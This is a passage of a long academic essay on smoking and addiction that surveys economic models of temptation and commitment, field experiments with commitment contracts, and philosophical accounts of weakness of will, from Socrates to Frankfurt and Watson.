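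They also used the estimates to compare policies. Holding everyone to their advance orders would leave about 15% of people worse off by the advance ranking, since some of those orders were poor choices, and about 30% worse off by the ranking at the door. Holding only those customers whose unchanged choices counted against the exchange to their orders would affect about a fifth of people, and would leave 0.2% worse off by the advance ranking and 7% by the ranking at the door. A shop would first have to watch each customer choose both in advance and at the door, and then refuse the crisps to only some of them.

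## Temptation, self-control and the demand for commitment

Customers who expect to be tempted by crisps could ask a shop in advance not to offer them. Some smokers similarly try to put cigarettes out of their own reach. The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote about a man who grinds his cigarettes up in the waste disposal, swears never to smoke again, and three hours later is out looking for a shop that is still open. Destroying the pack was a *commitment device*, an arrangement by which a person removes or penalises an option they expect to find tempting. On the ordinary economic view, it makes no sense, because he could have kept the pack and not smoked, without losing the several dollars it cost.

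Schelling argued that a smoker is in effect two people, one who wants "clean lungs and long life" and another who adores tobacco. Harris, Gerstenblüth and Triunfo (2018), in *The cigarette smoker as two-self economic man*, quote this along with Richard Thaler's observation that many smokers buy single packs, although cartons are cheaper, to help ration themselves. Some of the Uruguayan smokers they studied helped the self that adores tobacco by covering up the health warnings on their packs or looking away from them.

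Describing the struggle as one between two selves doesn't explain much until someone says what each self wants and when each is in charge. Models of present bias assume a new self each day who favours that day. In 2001, the Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed an alternative in which a smoker has only one self, who would rather not have cigarettes around.

### Ranking menus

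Gul and Pesendorfer's person ranks menus as well as the items on them. Each item has two numbers. The first, u, measures how good the item would be for her if it were the only thing on the menu. The second, v, measures how tempting it is. From any menu she picks the item with the highest total of u and v, and the menu is worth

max(u + v) − max(v)

where each maximum is taken over everything on the menu. The second term is the pull of the most tempting item there, and she pays for it whether or not she gives in.

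Suppose gum has a u of 4 and a v of 0, while a cigarette has a u of 1 and a v of 2. A menu with only gum is worth 4, and a menu with only the cigarette is worth 3 − 2, or 1. With both on the menu, gum totals 4 and the cigarette 3, so she chews the gum, but the menu is worth only 4 − 2, or 2, because resisting the cigarette takes self-control. She would therefore give up something to have the cigarette removed, even though she wasn't going to smoke it.

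If the cigarette's v rises to 5, its total is 6, so she smokes, and the menu with both items is worth 6 − 5, or 1. Gum by itself is still worth 4, because u hasn't changed. Resisting would have left her with 4 − 5, or −1, so once the cigarette is in front of her, she does better to smoke it. In this model, she is right both to throw the pack away on Sunday and to accept a cigarette on Thursday if somebody offers her one.

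With present bias, her ranking of smoking and abstaining reverses as Thursday approaches. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, her preferences don't reverse. She always prefers having only gum to having both gum and a cigarette, and Thursday's choice shows only what she does when she isn't committed. A present-biased woman will pay to remove the cigarette only if she would otherwise smoke it, whereas a tempted woman may pay even if she would refuse it, to save herself the effort. This difference is hard to test in practice, because an ex-smoker who asks her friends not to smoke near her may want to save herself the effort of resisting, but she can rarely be certain that she would have resisted.

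### How smoking makes temptation stronger

*Harmful Addiction* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) extends the formula to drugs. It multiplies v by a weight, σ, which rises with how much of the drug the person used in the previous period, and it counts the effect of today's choice on later temptations. If we ignore these later effects, a woman who hasn't been smoking might have a σ of 1. Her temptation to smoke then has a strength of 2, and she resists. After a day of heavy smoking, her σ might be 2.5, which raises the strength of the temptation to 5, and she smokes again.

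Gul and Pesendorfer call a choice compulsive if the person would have chosen differently had she been able to commit beforehand. This condition is much weaker than requiring a desire that nobody could resist, and a man who planned to eat salad but ate cake would meet it. They call a drug addictive if using more of it makes the user compulsive in more situations.

Their addict's drug use rises until she checks into rehabilitation, which they treat as a costly commitment to go without drugs for one period, and then rises again until the next visit. She binges just before she goes in. Bingeing normally makes the next day's temptation worse, but that hardly matters if she will spend that day somewhere with no drugs. She also cuts down when she expects prices to rise, because she will have to restrain herself more after the increase and doesn't want to have a high σ then. She therefore passes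 the announced-tax test, as do Becker and Murphy's planner and Gruber and Kőszegi's present-biased smoker.

The models disagree about whether a tax helps her. Take the smoker whose cigarette has a v of 5, and suppose a tax lowers its u from 1 to −2. The cigarette now totals 3 against 4 for the gum, so she stops smoking. But the shop still sells cigarettes and she can still afford them, so the temptation is as strong as before, and her menu is worth 4 − 5, or −1, down from 1 before the tax. The tax has therefore left her worse off even though she quit. A ban that actually removed cigarettes would have raised the value of her menu to 4.

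Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a tax can help in this model only if it is high enough to put some of the drug out of reach. The result depends on their assumption that the drug alone determines the temptation, regardless of what she would have to give up to buy it. But a $30 pack may be less tempting than a $10 one, and Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that a tax could help under a more general description of temptation.

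In a 2002 Connecticut poll on adding 61 cents to the cigarette tax, 66% of smokers were against the increase and 32% were in favour, while 78% of non-smokers were in favour. This fits a model in which taxes hurt smokers, but naive present-biased smokers would also vote against the tax, since they expect to quit soon anyway.

### Are smokers happier when cigarettes cost more?

In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) tried to settle the matter using people's reports of their own happiness. Their data came from an American survey covering 1973 to 1998 and a Canadian one covering 1985 to 1998, which had 100,663 respondents according to the World Database of Happiness. American states and Canadian provinces raised their cigarette taxes at different times, so they could compare changes in reported happiness where the tax rose with changes where it stayed the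 same.

They used age, sex, education, income, marital status, churchgoing and other characteristics to estimate how likely each person was to smoke. They then checked whether the happiness of likely smokers rose relative to that of unlikely smokers when the tax went up. They couldn't compare actual smokers with non-smokers because a tax changes who smokes, and those who quit because of it are among the people it may have helped.

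Higher cigarette taxes made predicted smokers less likely to be unhappy in both the United States and Canada. In the United States, each extra cent of tax lowered the chance that a predicted smoker was "not too happy" by 0.156 percentage points. In Canada, each cent lowered the chance of being unhappy by 0.048 points. The results held when Gruber and Mullainathan allowed for separate trends in each state and for unemployment, and taxes on beer and petrol had no similar effect.

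The effects are suspiciously large, though. A 50-cent tax in the United States would raise a likely smoker's happiness as much as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest. Gruber and Mullainathan calculate that cutting smoking by 60% would, if the pattern continued, remove all unhappiness among American smokers. That is implausible, so either the effect tails off quickly or something else was improving the lives of likely smokers in the places that raised taxes. The working paper concludes that higher cigarette taxes improve welfare, but the published version of *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier* concludes only that the effects on welfare are "far more complex" than simple rational models suggest.

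If the finding is right, it counts against Gul and Pesendorfer's model as well as Becker and Murphy's, as Gruber and Mullainathan point out. Gul and Pesendorfer reply with an analogy. Suppose a government forces everyone to have a painful operation with a small benefit. People surveyed some time later will be happier, because the pain is over and the benefit continues, but the operation may still not have been worth it. This is a reasonable objection for smokers who quit, since they may be past withdrawal when they are surveyed. It works less well for those who still smoke, since they pay the higher price every day. Gruber and Mullainathan considered a similar explanation, in which time-consistent smokers suffer early and benefit later, and concluded that it didn't fit their data.

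### A contract to stop smoking

If smokers want fewer options, they should accept commitment devices. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested this with 2,000 smokers on the island of Mindanao in the Philippines. Staff from a local bank approached people in the street and offered a contract to 781 of them, chosen at random. Anyone who signed opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and could deposit more but not withdraw. After six months the bank gave a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back without interest, and the bank gave the other signers' money to charity.

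Of the 781, 83 (11%) signed. By the end, the average signer had deposited about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income and about six months' spending on cigarettes. Signers were keener to quit than those who refused, with 29% wanting to stop immediately, compared with 16%. They were also more likely to say they avoided situations that made them want to smoke, as one would expect of people who foresee their own lapses.

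Twelve months after the offer, when no money was at stake any longer, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom 9 to 15% passed, depending on what one assumes about people who weren't tested. This is a large effect for a cheap programme, but the evidence for it is thinner than it looks. Even 3.4 points of 781 people is about 27 extra non-smokers, and only 21 of the 83 signers passed the 12-month test. Unless the offer also helped people who turned it down, which Giné and colleagues think possible, luck must account for some of the effect. The estimate is only about twice its standard error. (Karlan was also president of a company that offers such contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board, as they disclose.)

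At six months, 54 of the 83 signers had failed and lost their deposits, although they had put in about 280 pesos on average, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. Other commitment schemes have had similar trouble. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment in which people on low incomes chose their own savings plan and penalty for missing payments. Of those who signed up, 55% defaulted and lost money. The penalties may have been too small to overcome the temptation to spend.

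The results for food and exercise are no more encouraging. In Sadoff and colleagues' grocery experiment, customers who had changed their orders were less willing than other customers to be bound by their orders. *The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change*, a review of programmes for overweight adults, found three studies that compared commitment with minimal contact and measured physical activity over the first few months. In two, contracts that set activity goals did not make people more active, but the third found an improvement in fitness.

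### What signing a contract shows

Paying to put cigarettes out of reach is some evidence that a person really wants not to smoke, but it isn't proof, because people also sign contracts for other reasons. The smokers in Mindanao risked their own money, which is stronger evidence than telling a doctor they wanted to quit. However, one of three clients interviewed three years later said he had joined at first because his wife had cancer and he wanted to save for her medicine.

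In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) looked for people who sign commitment contracts without good reason. They asked 1,248 members of an American gym to choose between a certain $80 and $80 that they would get only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. The conditional $80 can never pay more than the certain one, so the only sensible reason to choose it is to make oneself go. When the target was at least eight visits, 64% chose the conditional payment, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

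Carrera and colleagues then offered the same members $80 if they went to the gym *less* often than the target. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the target. Nearly half of the people who took a contract to go at least 12 times, for example, also took one to go fewer than 12 times, though no one can sensibly want both. They hadn't confused the two contracts, since the people who chose both could still tell which one they were more likely to fulfil. Carrera and colleagues think some members misjudged the value of the contracts, while others like to say yes or felt they ought to.

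Mistakes like these matter most when few people really want the contract. If 5% want it and everyone chooses wrongly a tenth of the time, 14% will sign, and about two thirds of them will be people who didn't want it. By the same arithmetic, very few of the 11% who signed in Mindanao may have really wanted to bind themselves. But I wouldn't dismiss them all as confused, because four in five made further deposits, and few people make the same mistake every fortnight for six months. Social pressure is harder to rule out. When the bank sent someone to collect the deposits each week, 12% of smokers signed, compared with only 4% when it didn't, though the collector also saved them a trip to the bank.

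What members would pay for a bonus on each visit was a better sign of whether they wanted help. Someone who expects to go eight times should value a bonus of $1 a visit at about $8. If she would pay more than that, she must also value the extra visits the bonus would lead her to make. On average, members valued each extra visit at $1.78 to $3.00, so many of them seem to have known that they had a self-control problem. But those who valued the extra visits most were no more likely to take the contracts. When Carrera and colleagues told some members how often they had actually been going, and that people at this gym tend to overestimate their attendance, fewer of them took contracts to go more. Presumably they now saw that they might lose the $80.

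Members who received the contract for 12 visits went about three and a half more times. Yet Carrera and colleagues estimate that it left the people who wanted it $18.69 worse off on average, even judged by their long-run preferences. About a third missed the target and lost the money, and others put off their visits and had to cram them in at the end.

### What refusing one shows

Most smokers offered the contract in Mindanao refused it, including about seven in eight of those who said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives. Their refusal doesn't show that they preferred to smoke, because a naive smoker sees no need for a contract and a sophisticated one may expect to fail even with it. Suppose a contract puts $200 at risk. A woman who thinks it would raise her chance of quitting from 10% to 40% expects to lose $120, so signing makes sense if having quit is worth more than $400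 to her. If she thought it would raise her chance only from 5% to 10%, she would expect to lose $180, and having quit would have to be worth more than $3,600. A woman in the second position may want to quit just as much as one in the first, and need help more.

Kőszegi and Rabin add a subtler reason in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. A person might be happier with only an apple in the house than with an apple and some candy, yet never get rid of the candy, because that would mean admitting she is too weak to resist it. Gul and Pesendorfer would conclude from her choice that she is no better off without the candy. Kőszegi and Rabin observe that no choice she makes between menus could reveal that she would be happier without it, and that in simple cases her choices would match those of someone who naively expects the candy not to bother her.

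Small changes in the offer also affect how many people accept. In *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices*, 52.9% of pupils took part when the school enrolled them unless they objected, compared with 36.2% when they had to sign up themselves. The change in enrolment method is unlikely to have given one pupil in six a new wish for self-control.

### The self who signs and the self who pays

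Even when a commitment is deliberate and well informed, it is an open question whether it has a better claim than the person's later wish to break it. Gul and Pesendorfer argue that it does. They describe a smoker who has thrown out his last pack and then visits a friend, who offers him a cigarette, which he takes. The friend's spouse is annoyed, because the friend knew the smoker was trying to quit. The friend answers that an earlier self wanted to quit, and that the self who came to visit was happy to smoke. Gul and Pesendorfer think this is a poor excuse, and that we recognise it as one because we think of the smoker as a single person whom the offer harmed.

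Most people would agree that the friend behaved badly, probably because they assume that the smoker had good reasons to quit, had thought about them, and will be sorry next week. If he had smoked contentedly for twenty years and thrown the pack away in a temper after a quarrel with his mother, the friend's offer would look kind. He gave up an option in advance in both cases, so the act of committing can't explain the difference.

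The person who commits may also know less about what is at stake. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a dose of a heroin substitute at a fixed time in the future. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were going without, though all of them had been through withdrawal before. A smoker who signs a contract just after a cigarette could likewise underestimate how much he will want the next one. People can also commit themselves in a bad moment, as a hungry man would if he paid in advance for a week of cake.

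A harder case is a woman with anorexia who asks her brother to lock the kitchen at night because she expects to be tempted to eat. She has asked calmly and many times, and she correctly predicts that she will eat if he leaves it open. In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, going without food has the higher u and eating has the higher v, as with the gum and the cigarette. Yet her brother should leave the kitchen unlocked, because her appetite is a better guide to her welfare than her plan to go without food.

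## Acting against one's better judgement

If her brother leaves the kitchen unlocked, the woman with anorexia may eat at midnight while thinking that she ought to stop. A smoker can light a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't. Both seem to do on purpose what they judge to be worse, which philosophers call weakness of will or *akrasia*, a Greek word for lack of self-control. An akratic smoker has to judge, as she lights up, that it would be better not to smoke. Present bias alone doesn't produce akrasia, because a present-biased smoker ranks smoking first by then.

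### Socrates and Aristotle

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that nobody who knows, or even believes, that a better course is open to him will carry on with a worse one. He admits that most people disagree and say that they choose the worse course because pleasure overcomes them. But suppose that "better" just means bringing more pleasure and less pain over a lifetime. A smoker who gives this excuse is then saying that she chose less pleasure because pleasure overcame her, which sounds absurd. Socrates concludes that she must have measured wrongly. Near pleasures look larger than distant ones, as near objects do, and she lacks skill in measuring them.

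This argument works only if her estimate of the total is the only thing that can move her. But a pleasure she can have soon might tempt her more than she thinks it should. A cigarette might still tempt a smoker who has judged its value correctly, just as the moon looks bigger near the horizon even to an astronomer who knows that it isn't.

Aristotle objected in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' view plainly contradicts what people observe, though he concedes a good deal to it in his own explanation. He says a person can have knowledge without using it, as people do when asleep, mad or drunk. A drunk can recite a philosopher's verses without understanding them, and a smoker who says "I really shouldn't" may be doing much the same. Aristotle also distinguishes people who deliberate and then abandon their conclusion from impetuous people, who act before deliberating.

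### Choices that reveal judgements

In 1952, the British philosopher R. M. Hare defended a modern version of Socrates' denial that people act against their better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out his argument. Hare thinks that the function of a judgement like "I ought to abstain" is to guide conduct. People who sincerely accept that judgement are telling themselves to abstain, and accepting a command to themselves means obeying it if they can. So, in Hare's view, a woman who smokes when she is able to abstain does not really think she ought to abstain. He concludes that the surest way to learn someone's moral principles is to study what they do.

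Economists who infer a smoker's preferences from her purchases reason much as Hare does. Samuelson inferred a shopper's preference ranking from what she bought, and Hare infers a person's judgement from what she did. Both approaches allow the same two ways to explain away cases where someone seems to act against her own judgement. They can say that the smoker couldn't have abstained, as Leshner says of addicts and Hare says of Medea, whom passion drove to kill her children. Or they can say that she didn't mean it when she said she ought to quit. Niemietz thinks smokers say it to look respectable, and Hare thinks such people use "ought" in inverted commas, to report what others would say.

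Some people who act against their better judgement are helpless, and others don't mean the judgement, but these explanations don't cover every case. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described helping himself to two portions of an ice-cream pudding when there was only one for each person at the table. He did not snatch or gobble, and he observed that people often give in to temptation calmly. Likewise, a smoker may stroll to the shop and chat with the assistant, thinking throughout that she is making a mistake. Hare has to say either that she is helpless or that she doesn't mean it, and his only reason is that his theory requires it.

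### Davidson's puzzle

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought it certain that people act against their better judgement, and in a paper published in 1970 he tried to explain why this seems impossible. Applied to a smoker, the puzzle consists of three claims:

1. If she wants to abstain more than she wants to smoke, and believes she is free to do either, then she will abstain if she does either intentionally.
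2. If she judges that it would be better to abstain than to smoke, then she wants to abstain more than she wants to smoke.
3. Sometimes she smokes intentionally, believing she is free to abstain, while judging that it would be better to abstain.

Each claim is plausible, but the first two together seem to rule out the third. Davidson's solution is to distinguish the judgement "in the light of everything I have considered, abstaining is better" from the plain judgement "abstaining is better". The Stanford entry compares the first to the judgement of a detective who can think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it, since he may want more evidence. Davidson's smoker similarly sees that her reasons favour abstaining, but she never makes the plain judgement. The second claim is only about the plain judgement, so all three claims can be true.

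Davidson still thinks the smoker is irrational, even though she hasn't contradicted herself. She breaks what he calls the principle of continence, that a person should do what she judges best given all the available reasons. She has a reason to smoke but, in her own judgement, no good enough reason to smoke *rather than* abstain.

The philosopher Michael Bratman replied to Davidson with the case of Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend points this out, Sam says he thinks it would be best to stop, but he is drinking anyway. He doesn't seem to be waiting for more evidence. Davidson has to say that Sam has not really concluded that stopping is better, and the only sign of this is that Sam keeps drinking. This puts Davidson very close to Hare's position.

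A simpler solution is to separate two meanings of "wants more": that a desire has more power to move a person, or that she ranks its object higher. If it means power, the first claim is nearly a truism, but the second is false of anyone with a bad craving. If it means ranking, the second claim is plausible, but the first is false, because people don't always do what they rank highest. Alfred Mele argues that the strength of a desire can differ from how much a person values its object. An economist who infers that a smoker ranks smoking first because she buys cigarettes assumes that the two always match.

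Critics of Mele's approach worry that it turns weakness into compulsion, since a desire that a smoker doesn't endorse appears to push her into smoking. But a desire can be stronger than she thinks it should be without being irresistible. She acts freely if she could have overcome it by some means open to her, such as leaving the room.

### Three smokers

People use "weakness of will" for at least three different failures. Ruth lights a cigarette while judging that it would be better not to. Nadia thought all day that she shouldn't smoke, but when the craving comes she thinks "one won't matter", smokes, and later regrets it. Joan has never been sure that quitting is worth the trouble, but on New Year's Day she resolved to stop, knowing that she would have cravings. Tonight she drops the resolution because of a craving.

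Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, make the best case that people like Ruth exist. They argue that beliefs that would weaken an ordinary desire don't weaken an addictive one, so an addict may see nothing good in her drug and still want it intensely. Her desire works more like an intention than a consideration she weighs, and leads to action unless she checks it. Holton and Berridge also point out that former addicts who have been through withdrawal are much more likely to take drugs than people who never started. If addiction were an ordinary choice, these former addicts should be the least likely to take them, because they know better than anyone how bad addiction is and no longer face the difficulty of stopping.

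This shows that knowing about the harm doesn't remove the desire, but it doesn't show that an addict still judges abstaining better at the moment she relapses. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks she usually doesn't. In *Addiction as a disorder of belief* (2014), he argues that addicts swing between two sincere judgements. Away from the drug, they judge that they should abstain. A cue then revives the favourable view of the drug they had when they first used it, and they judge that they should take it, perhaps just this once. They swing back once they have used or have been away from the cue for long enough. Levy's explanation relies on a theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and revises its beliefs when the predictions fail, and he admits that this is speculative.

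According to Levy, Nadia hasn't simply changed her mind, because her new judgement doesn't last, she regrets acting on it, and she had already taken the pleasures of smoking into account when she decided to abstain. Regret and brevity are weak evidence by themselves, because a person can also be right briefly. But if she had already allowed for an evening as bad as this one, she has no new reason to judge differently.

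Joan fits the philosopher Richard Holton's account of weakness of will. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but cheerfully says he has no intention of doing so. The man is akratic, yet few people would call him weak-willed. They would if he kept vowing to stop and kept giving in. Holton therefore defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the very desires it was meant to defeat. The revision must be unreasonable, because someone who resolves to go two days without water to see what it feels like, and then becomes desperately thirsty, would be foolish to persist.

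Holton's account also explains why Nadia's thought is so hard to answer. To resist this cigarette for the sake of quitting, she has to believe that resisting it will lead her to quit and that smoking it will stop her from quitting. Neither is obviously true. Refusing the first cigarette may be easy compared with refusing the next fifty, and many people quit only after several failed attempts. A resolution helps because it lets her refuse the cigarette without having to convince herself of both claims every evening.

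Survey evidence has since made Holton less sure that his definition matches ordinary usage. After Mele challenged the definition, May and Holton concluded in *What in the world is weakness of will?* that people apply the term to a loose cluster of failings. Most addicts who relapse probably resemble both Ruth and Joan in some ways. The psychologist Nick Heather argues that addicts typically act against both their present judgement and their earlier resolutions. The philosopher Edmund Henden replies that many addicts put as much effort into abstaining as people normally need to succeed at a task, so "lack of willpower" describes their trouble poorly.

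Only Ruth acts against her judgement at the moment she lights the cigarette. At nine o'clock Nadia does what she then thinks best, and her behaviour conflicts with her judgement only if we compare that hour with the rest of her day. Joan's smoking conflicts with her plan, but she never ranked quitting above smoking. A survey that counted her resolution as a wish to quit would wrongly show a gap between her preference and her behaviour.

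### Telling them apart

Asking each woman what she thinks as she lights up may not settle whether her judgement has changed. Ruth's "I shouldn't" may only repeat what other people say, as Hare would suspect. Or she may know that she shouldn't smoke only as she knows her own address, without having it in mind. Levy makes this second point in *Resisting 'Weakness of the Will'* (2011), and adds that people are unreliable about their own motives. Examples in books may not settle the question either. When Levy reviewed Mele's *Backsliding*, he found that he could tell a coherent story about Mele's examples with or without a change of judgement.

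Levy cites experiments in which some people first did something that required self-control, such as watching a funny film without smiling, while a comparison group did an equally effortful task that required little of it. When choosing films to watch several days later, those who had used up their self-control picked fewer highbrow ones. Levy argues that a desire for immediate pleasure can't explain a choice about pleasure days away, so their judgement must have shifted. In another experiment, people in this depleted state found weak arguments more persuasive than the comparison group did, which could explain why someone at nine in the evening accepts that "one won't matter".

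There are two problems with this evidence. First, psychologists increasingly doubt that using self-control depletes it. *No Effect of Ego Depletion on Risk Taking* reports three preregistered studies, with 1,716 participants, that found no effect of a tiring task on people's willingness to take risks. Taking risks is different from giving in to temptation, but the researchers think the depletion effect may be tiny or nonexistent. Second, as Levy acknowledges in a footnote, the film choices reveal only a general shift in what people want. A smoker who makes an exception only for tonight will still choose to abstain tomorrow, just as Ruth would, so the test can't distinguish Ruth from someone who thinks one cigarette won't matter.

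A small bet on her own future smoking might better reveal what a smoker expects. "One won't matter" implies that she won't be smoking heavily by next week. If Nadia bets during a craving that she will smoke no more cigarettes over the next seven days, she probably believes what she is telling herself. If she predicts a hundred and lights up anyway, she didn't do so because she believed that one wouldn't matter, though she may have decided that the pleasure was worth it.

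What helps each woman is also evidence of where her self-control fails. In *The addict in us all*, Dill and Holton distinguish three points at which self-control can fail: when a person deliberates, when she forms an intention, and when she carries it out. Reminding Nadia that the last "just one" became a pack should help, because her deliberation went wrong. The same reminder should do little for Ruth, who already agrees and would be better off away from the cigarettes. Joan might benefit from a firm habit of not reconsidering whether to smoke.

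Levy also argues that addicts go to too much trouble to be acting against their judgement. They find money, contact a dealer, drive across town and look for somewhere private. This is a good argument against the claim that their urges are irresistible. It is weaker against Ruth, because people can carefully plan things they think are mistakes, such as booking a hotel for an affair they believe they should end.

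If Levy is right about most smokers, weakness of will as Davidson defined it may be rare. But it would be odd to praise Nadia for her consistency, because she avoids acting against her judgement by talking herself into a worse one. The philosopher Alison McIntyre argues that someone who gives in while staying clear about her reasons has usually done better than someone who invents an excuse.

### Is her better judgement what she wants?

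Suppose that Ruth is real, and that her brother has to decide whether she wants to smoke. He could argue that her judgement settles it:

1. What she wants is whatever she ranks highest when she counts everything that matters to her.
2. Her better judgement is the conclusion she reaches by weighing everything that matters to her.
3. When she acts against it, something other than what matters to her has moved her.
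4. So her judgement shows what she wants, and her smoking doesn't.

The first premise is just a definition of preference. The second describes what she is trying to do when she deliberates, but she may fail because she forgets something or gives it too little weight. The third is plausible if an ashtray set off her craving, but less so if she is smoking because her mother has just died and nothing else calms her.

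The philosopher Nomy Arpaly attacks the second and third premises together. Her example is Emily, who has always thought she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Over the years she grows restless and sad, but whenever she reconsiders, she dismisses these feelings and decides to carry on. Chemistry doesn't suit her, and she is very unlike the students who thrive in her department. One day she quits on impulse, purely because of how she feels, while still believing she ought to stay. Arpaly thinks quitting is rational because it fits Emily's other beliefs and desires much better than staying does. "An agent's best judgment is just another belief," she writes. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a passage from her later book in which she says that following a bad enough judgement can be much more irrational than acting against it.

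Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily still reasoned badly. They say she concluded that the balance of reasons favoured staying, ignored her own conclusion, and was lucky that this turned out well. Arpaly can answer that it wasn't luck if Emily's unhappiness was a response to how badly the work suited her. But the defenders' reply concerns whether Emily is rational, while someone close to her would want to know what she prefers, and a decision reached in a flawed way can still be a good guide to that.

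The most famous case of acting against one's better judgement is Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never harmed Huck. He sets out to report Jim, but when he meets two armed men looking for runaways, he lets them think that his father is on the raft with smallpox, and they hurry away. He feels that he has done wrong, but decides that he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up.

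Jonathan Bennett, who introduced the case in 1974, thought that Huck's sympathy overrode his bad moral principles. Arpaly thinks that Huck also acts for a good reason without recognising it as one, because he has come to see Jim as a person. On either reading, taking Huck's judgement to show what he most wanted would lead us to conclude that he wanted to hand over his friend. Huck also abandons a resolution when a contrary feeling arises, but on Holton's account that need not make him weak-willed, because he was right to abandon it.

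Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, replies that a careful reading of the novel doesn't support the lessons Bennett and Arpaly draw from it, especially given the final chapters. There, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate game of freeing Jim, which keeps Jim locked up far longer than necessary. This makes Huck's regard for Jim look less steady. But the difficulty for the second premise remains, because we can imagine a boy who acts as Bennett describes.

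A better reply is that Huck never formed a better judgement in the relevant sense, because by "wrong" he means against the rules he grew up with, and he never weighed those rules against his friendship with Jim. If he had, and still concluded that he should give Jim up, the case would be much harder. This reply rescues the argument but limits how far it applies to smokers, because many of their judgements are like Huck's. A smoker who says "I ought to quit" may be repeating what her doctor, the packet and her family say, without ever having weighed it against what cigarettes do for her. Her brother would then have to ask how she reached her judgement before he could rely on it.

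He can also ask what moves her when she acts against her judgement. Emily's unhappiness was about the life she was leading, and Huck's reluctance was about Jim. A craving that starts when a smoker passes an ashtray is little evidence of what she cares about, except that resisting it will be unpleasant. That is a good reason to trust Ruth's judgement over her smoking, provided that she allowed for the unpleasantness. But a woman of ninety may feel guilty about smoking because her doctor disapproves, while her evening cigarette on the porch is the best part of her day. In her case, the smoking may be better evidence of what she wants than the guilt.

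## Desires about one's own desires

The ninety-year-old woman who feels guilty about her evening cigarette may also wish she didn't want it. This wish is a *second-order desire*, a desire about which desires to have or to act on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that such desires make some of a person's other desires more truly her own. This fits the smoker who buys cigarettes after telling her doctor she wants to quit. She wants the cigarettes but doesn't want to act on that desire, so she can fairly say she smokes against her will. It fits the ninety-year-old woman less well if her wish comes only from her doctor's disapproval.

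### Frankfurt's three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or to refrain from it, such as the desire to smoke. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to have their craving so that he knows what it is like. He doesn't want to take the drug, and he may even put it out of his own reach beforehand. People with desires about their desires usually want a particular desire to move them all the way to action, not just to have it. Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*. A smoker has one if she wants her desire to abstain, rather than her craving, to determine what she does.

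Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physical dependence, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he sides with the desire to refrain. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would do what he could to revive his craving if it began to fade. The wanton may feel the same conflict as the unwilling addict, and may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt thinks all nonhuman animals and very young children are wantons too.

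All three could take the same dose at the same hour every day, and an observer who recorded only their drug use couldn't tell them apart. The observer would learn more by offering each of them a pill that permanently ended the craving. The unwilling addict would take it and the willing addict would refuse it. The wanton might do either, depending on which of his desires was stronger at the time.

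Frankfurt makes his addicts helpless so that he can argue about responsibility. He thinks the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, although he couldn't have done otherwise, because he has the will he wants. Someone who doubts that smokers are helpless can still distinguish willing smokers from unwilling ones. A contented smoker is willing even if he could stop tomorrow, and a woman who could resist each cigarette with an effort may still be sorry that she so often gives in to her craving.

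The philosopher Richard Jeffrey put a similar idea into the notation of preference in 1974. Write S for smoking, A for abstaining and ≻ for "ranks above". A smoker can have both of these preferences:

S ≻ A

(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)

A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining and also wish she preferred abstaining. These preferences are consistent, just as a man can dislike opera and wish he liked it. An economist who watches her buy cigarettes learns at most about the first preference. Her brother may know about both, but he still needs a reason to go by the second rather than the first.

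### Watson on valuing

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) replied that Frankfurt had started with the wrong question. A woman deciding whether to quit usually asks whether quitting is worth it, rather than which of her desires she wants to act on. If she decides that quitting is worth it, she will naturally want to act on her desire to abstain instead of her craving, but only because of that judgment. Watson therefore treats her values as fundamental and her second-order volitions as a by-product.

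Watson holds that valuing something means thinking it good or worth doing, and that people can want things they don't value at all. His examples are a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees anything good in the act. More often, a person sees some good in what she wants but wants it more strongly than she values it, as in Mele's account.

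For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. He calls these values her valuational system. Combined with her beliefs about the facts, they produce her judgement about what to do. Her motivational system is whatever actually moves her to act. The two systems must overlap a good deal, because we would doubt that she held values that never moved her. She acts unfreely when a desire moves her independently of her values.

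Watson and Frankfurt would agree about most smokers, but not all. Frankfurt allows that a person may form a second-order volition on a whim. A fifteen-year-old boy who has begun to want cigarettes might want that desire to lead him to smoke because a singer he admires smokes, even though he would say, when thinking calmly, that smoking is stupid. On Frankfurt's account he smokes willingly, but on Watson's he smokes against his values.

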